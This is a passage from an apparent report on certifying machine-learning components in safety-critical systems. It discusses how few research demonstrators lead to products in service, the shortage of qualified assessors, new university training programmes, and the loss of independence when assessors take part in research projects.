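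Few demonstrators lead to a product in service. Lloyd's Register Foundation credits York's 26 projects with helping organisations to make "evidence-based decisions", but its announcement doesn't mention any system that entered service as a result. The partners can fairly argue that a demonstrator is a cheap way to discover that a method doesn't work, and that £210,000 was too little to pay for certification. That defence is stronger when a programme publishes its failures, as the inspection companies did for safe.trAIn, because the next team can then see what to avoid.

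### Who will judge the evidence

Developers can hire machine-learning specialists faster than authorities can. Habli and colleagues cite work from 2008 on the imbalance in skills between developers and assessors, which learned components have since made worse. Authorities may not need many assessors. If 20 companies a year each submit a learned component, and each review takes two people six months, the authorities need 20 full-time assessors. But those 20 must understand both safety engineering and machine learning, and the companies they assess will pay well for the same skills.

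Universities are trying to train more people. York is one of 16 universities with public funding for a new doctoral centre in AI, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts*, and its centre specialises in safety. The centre recruited its first students for 2024. They will finish their four-year course in about 2028, and some will go to work for developers. DEEL contributes to a master's course in Toulouse, and Confiance.ai planned one with the engineering school CentraleSupélec. Master's courses are quicker than doctorates, but new graduates will still need several years of practice before they can challenge a manufacturer's chief engineer.

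Assessors can also learn by joining research projects, as the TÜV companies did in safe.trAIn. They see the evidence early and find out which parts of it are weak. But they lose some independence, because an assessor who helped to design a method may be slow to reject a product that follows it. An authority can reduce that risk by assigning the approval to a different assessor, if one is available.
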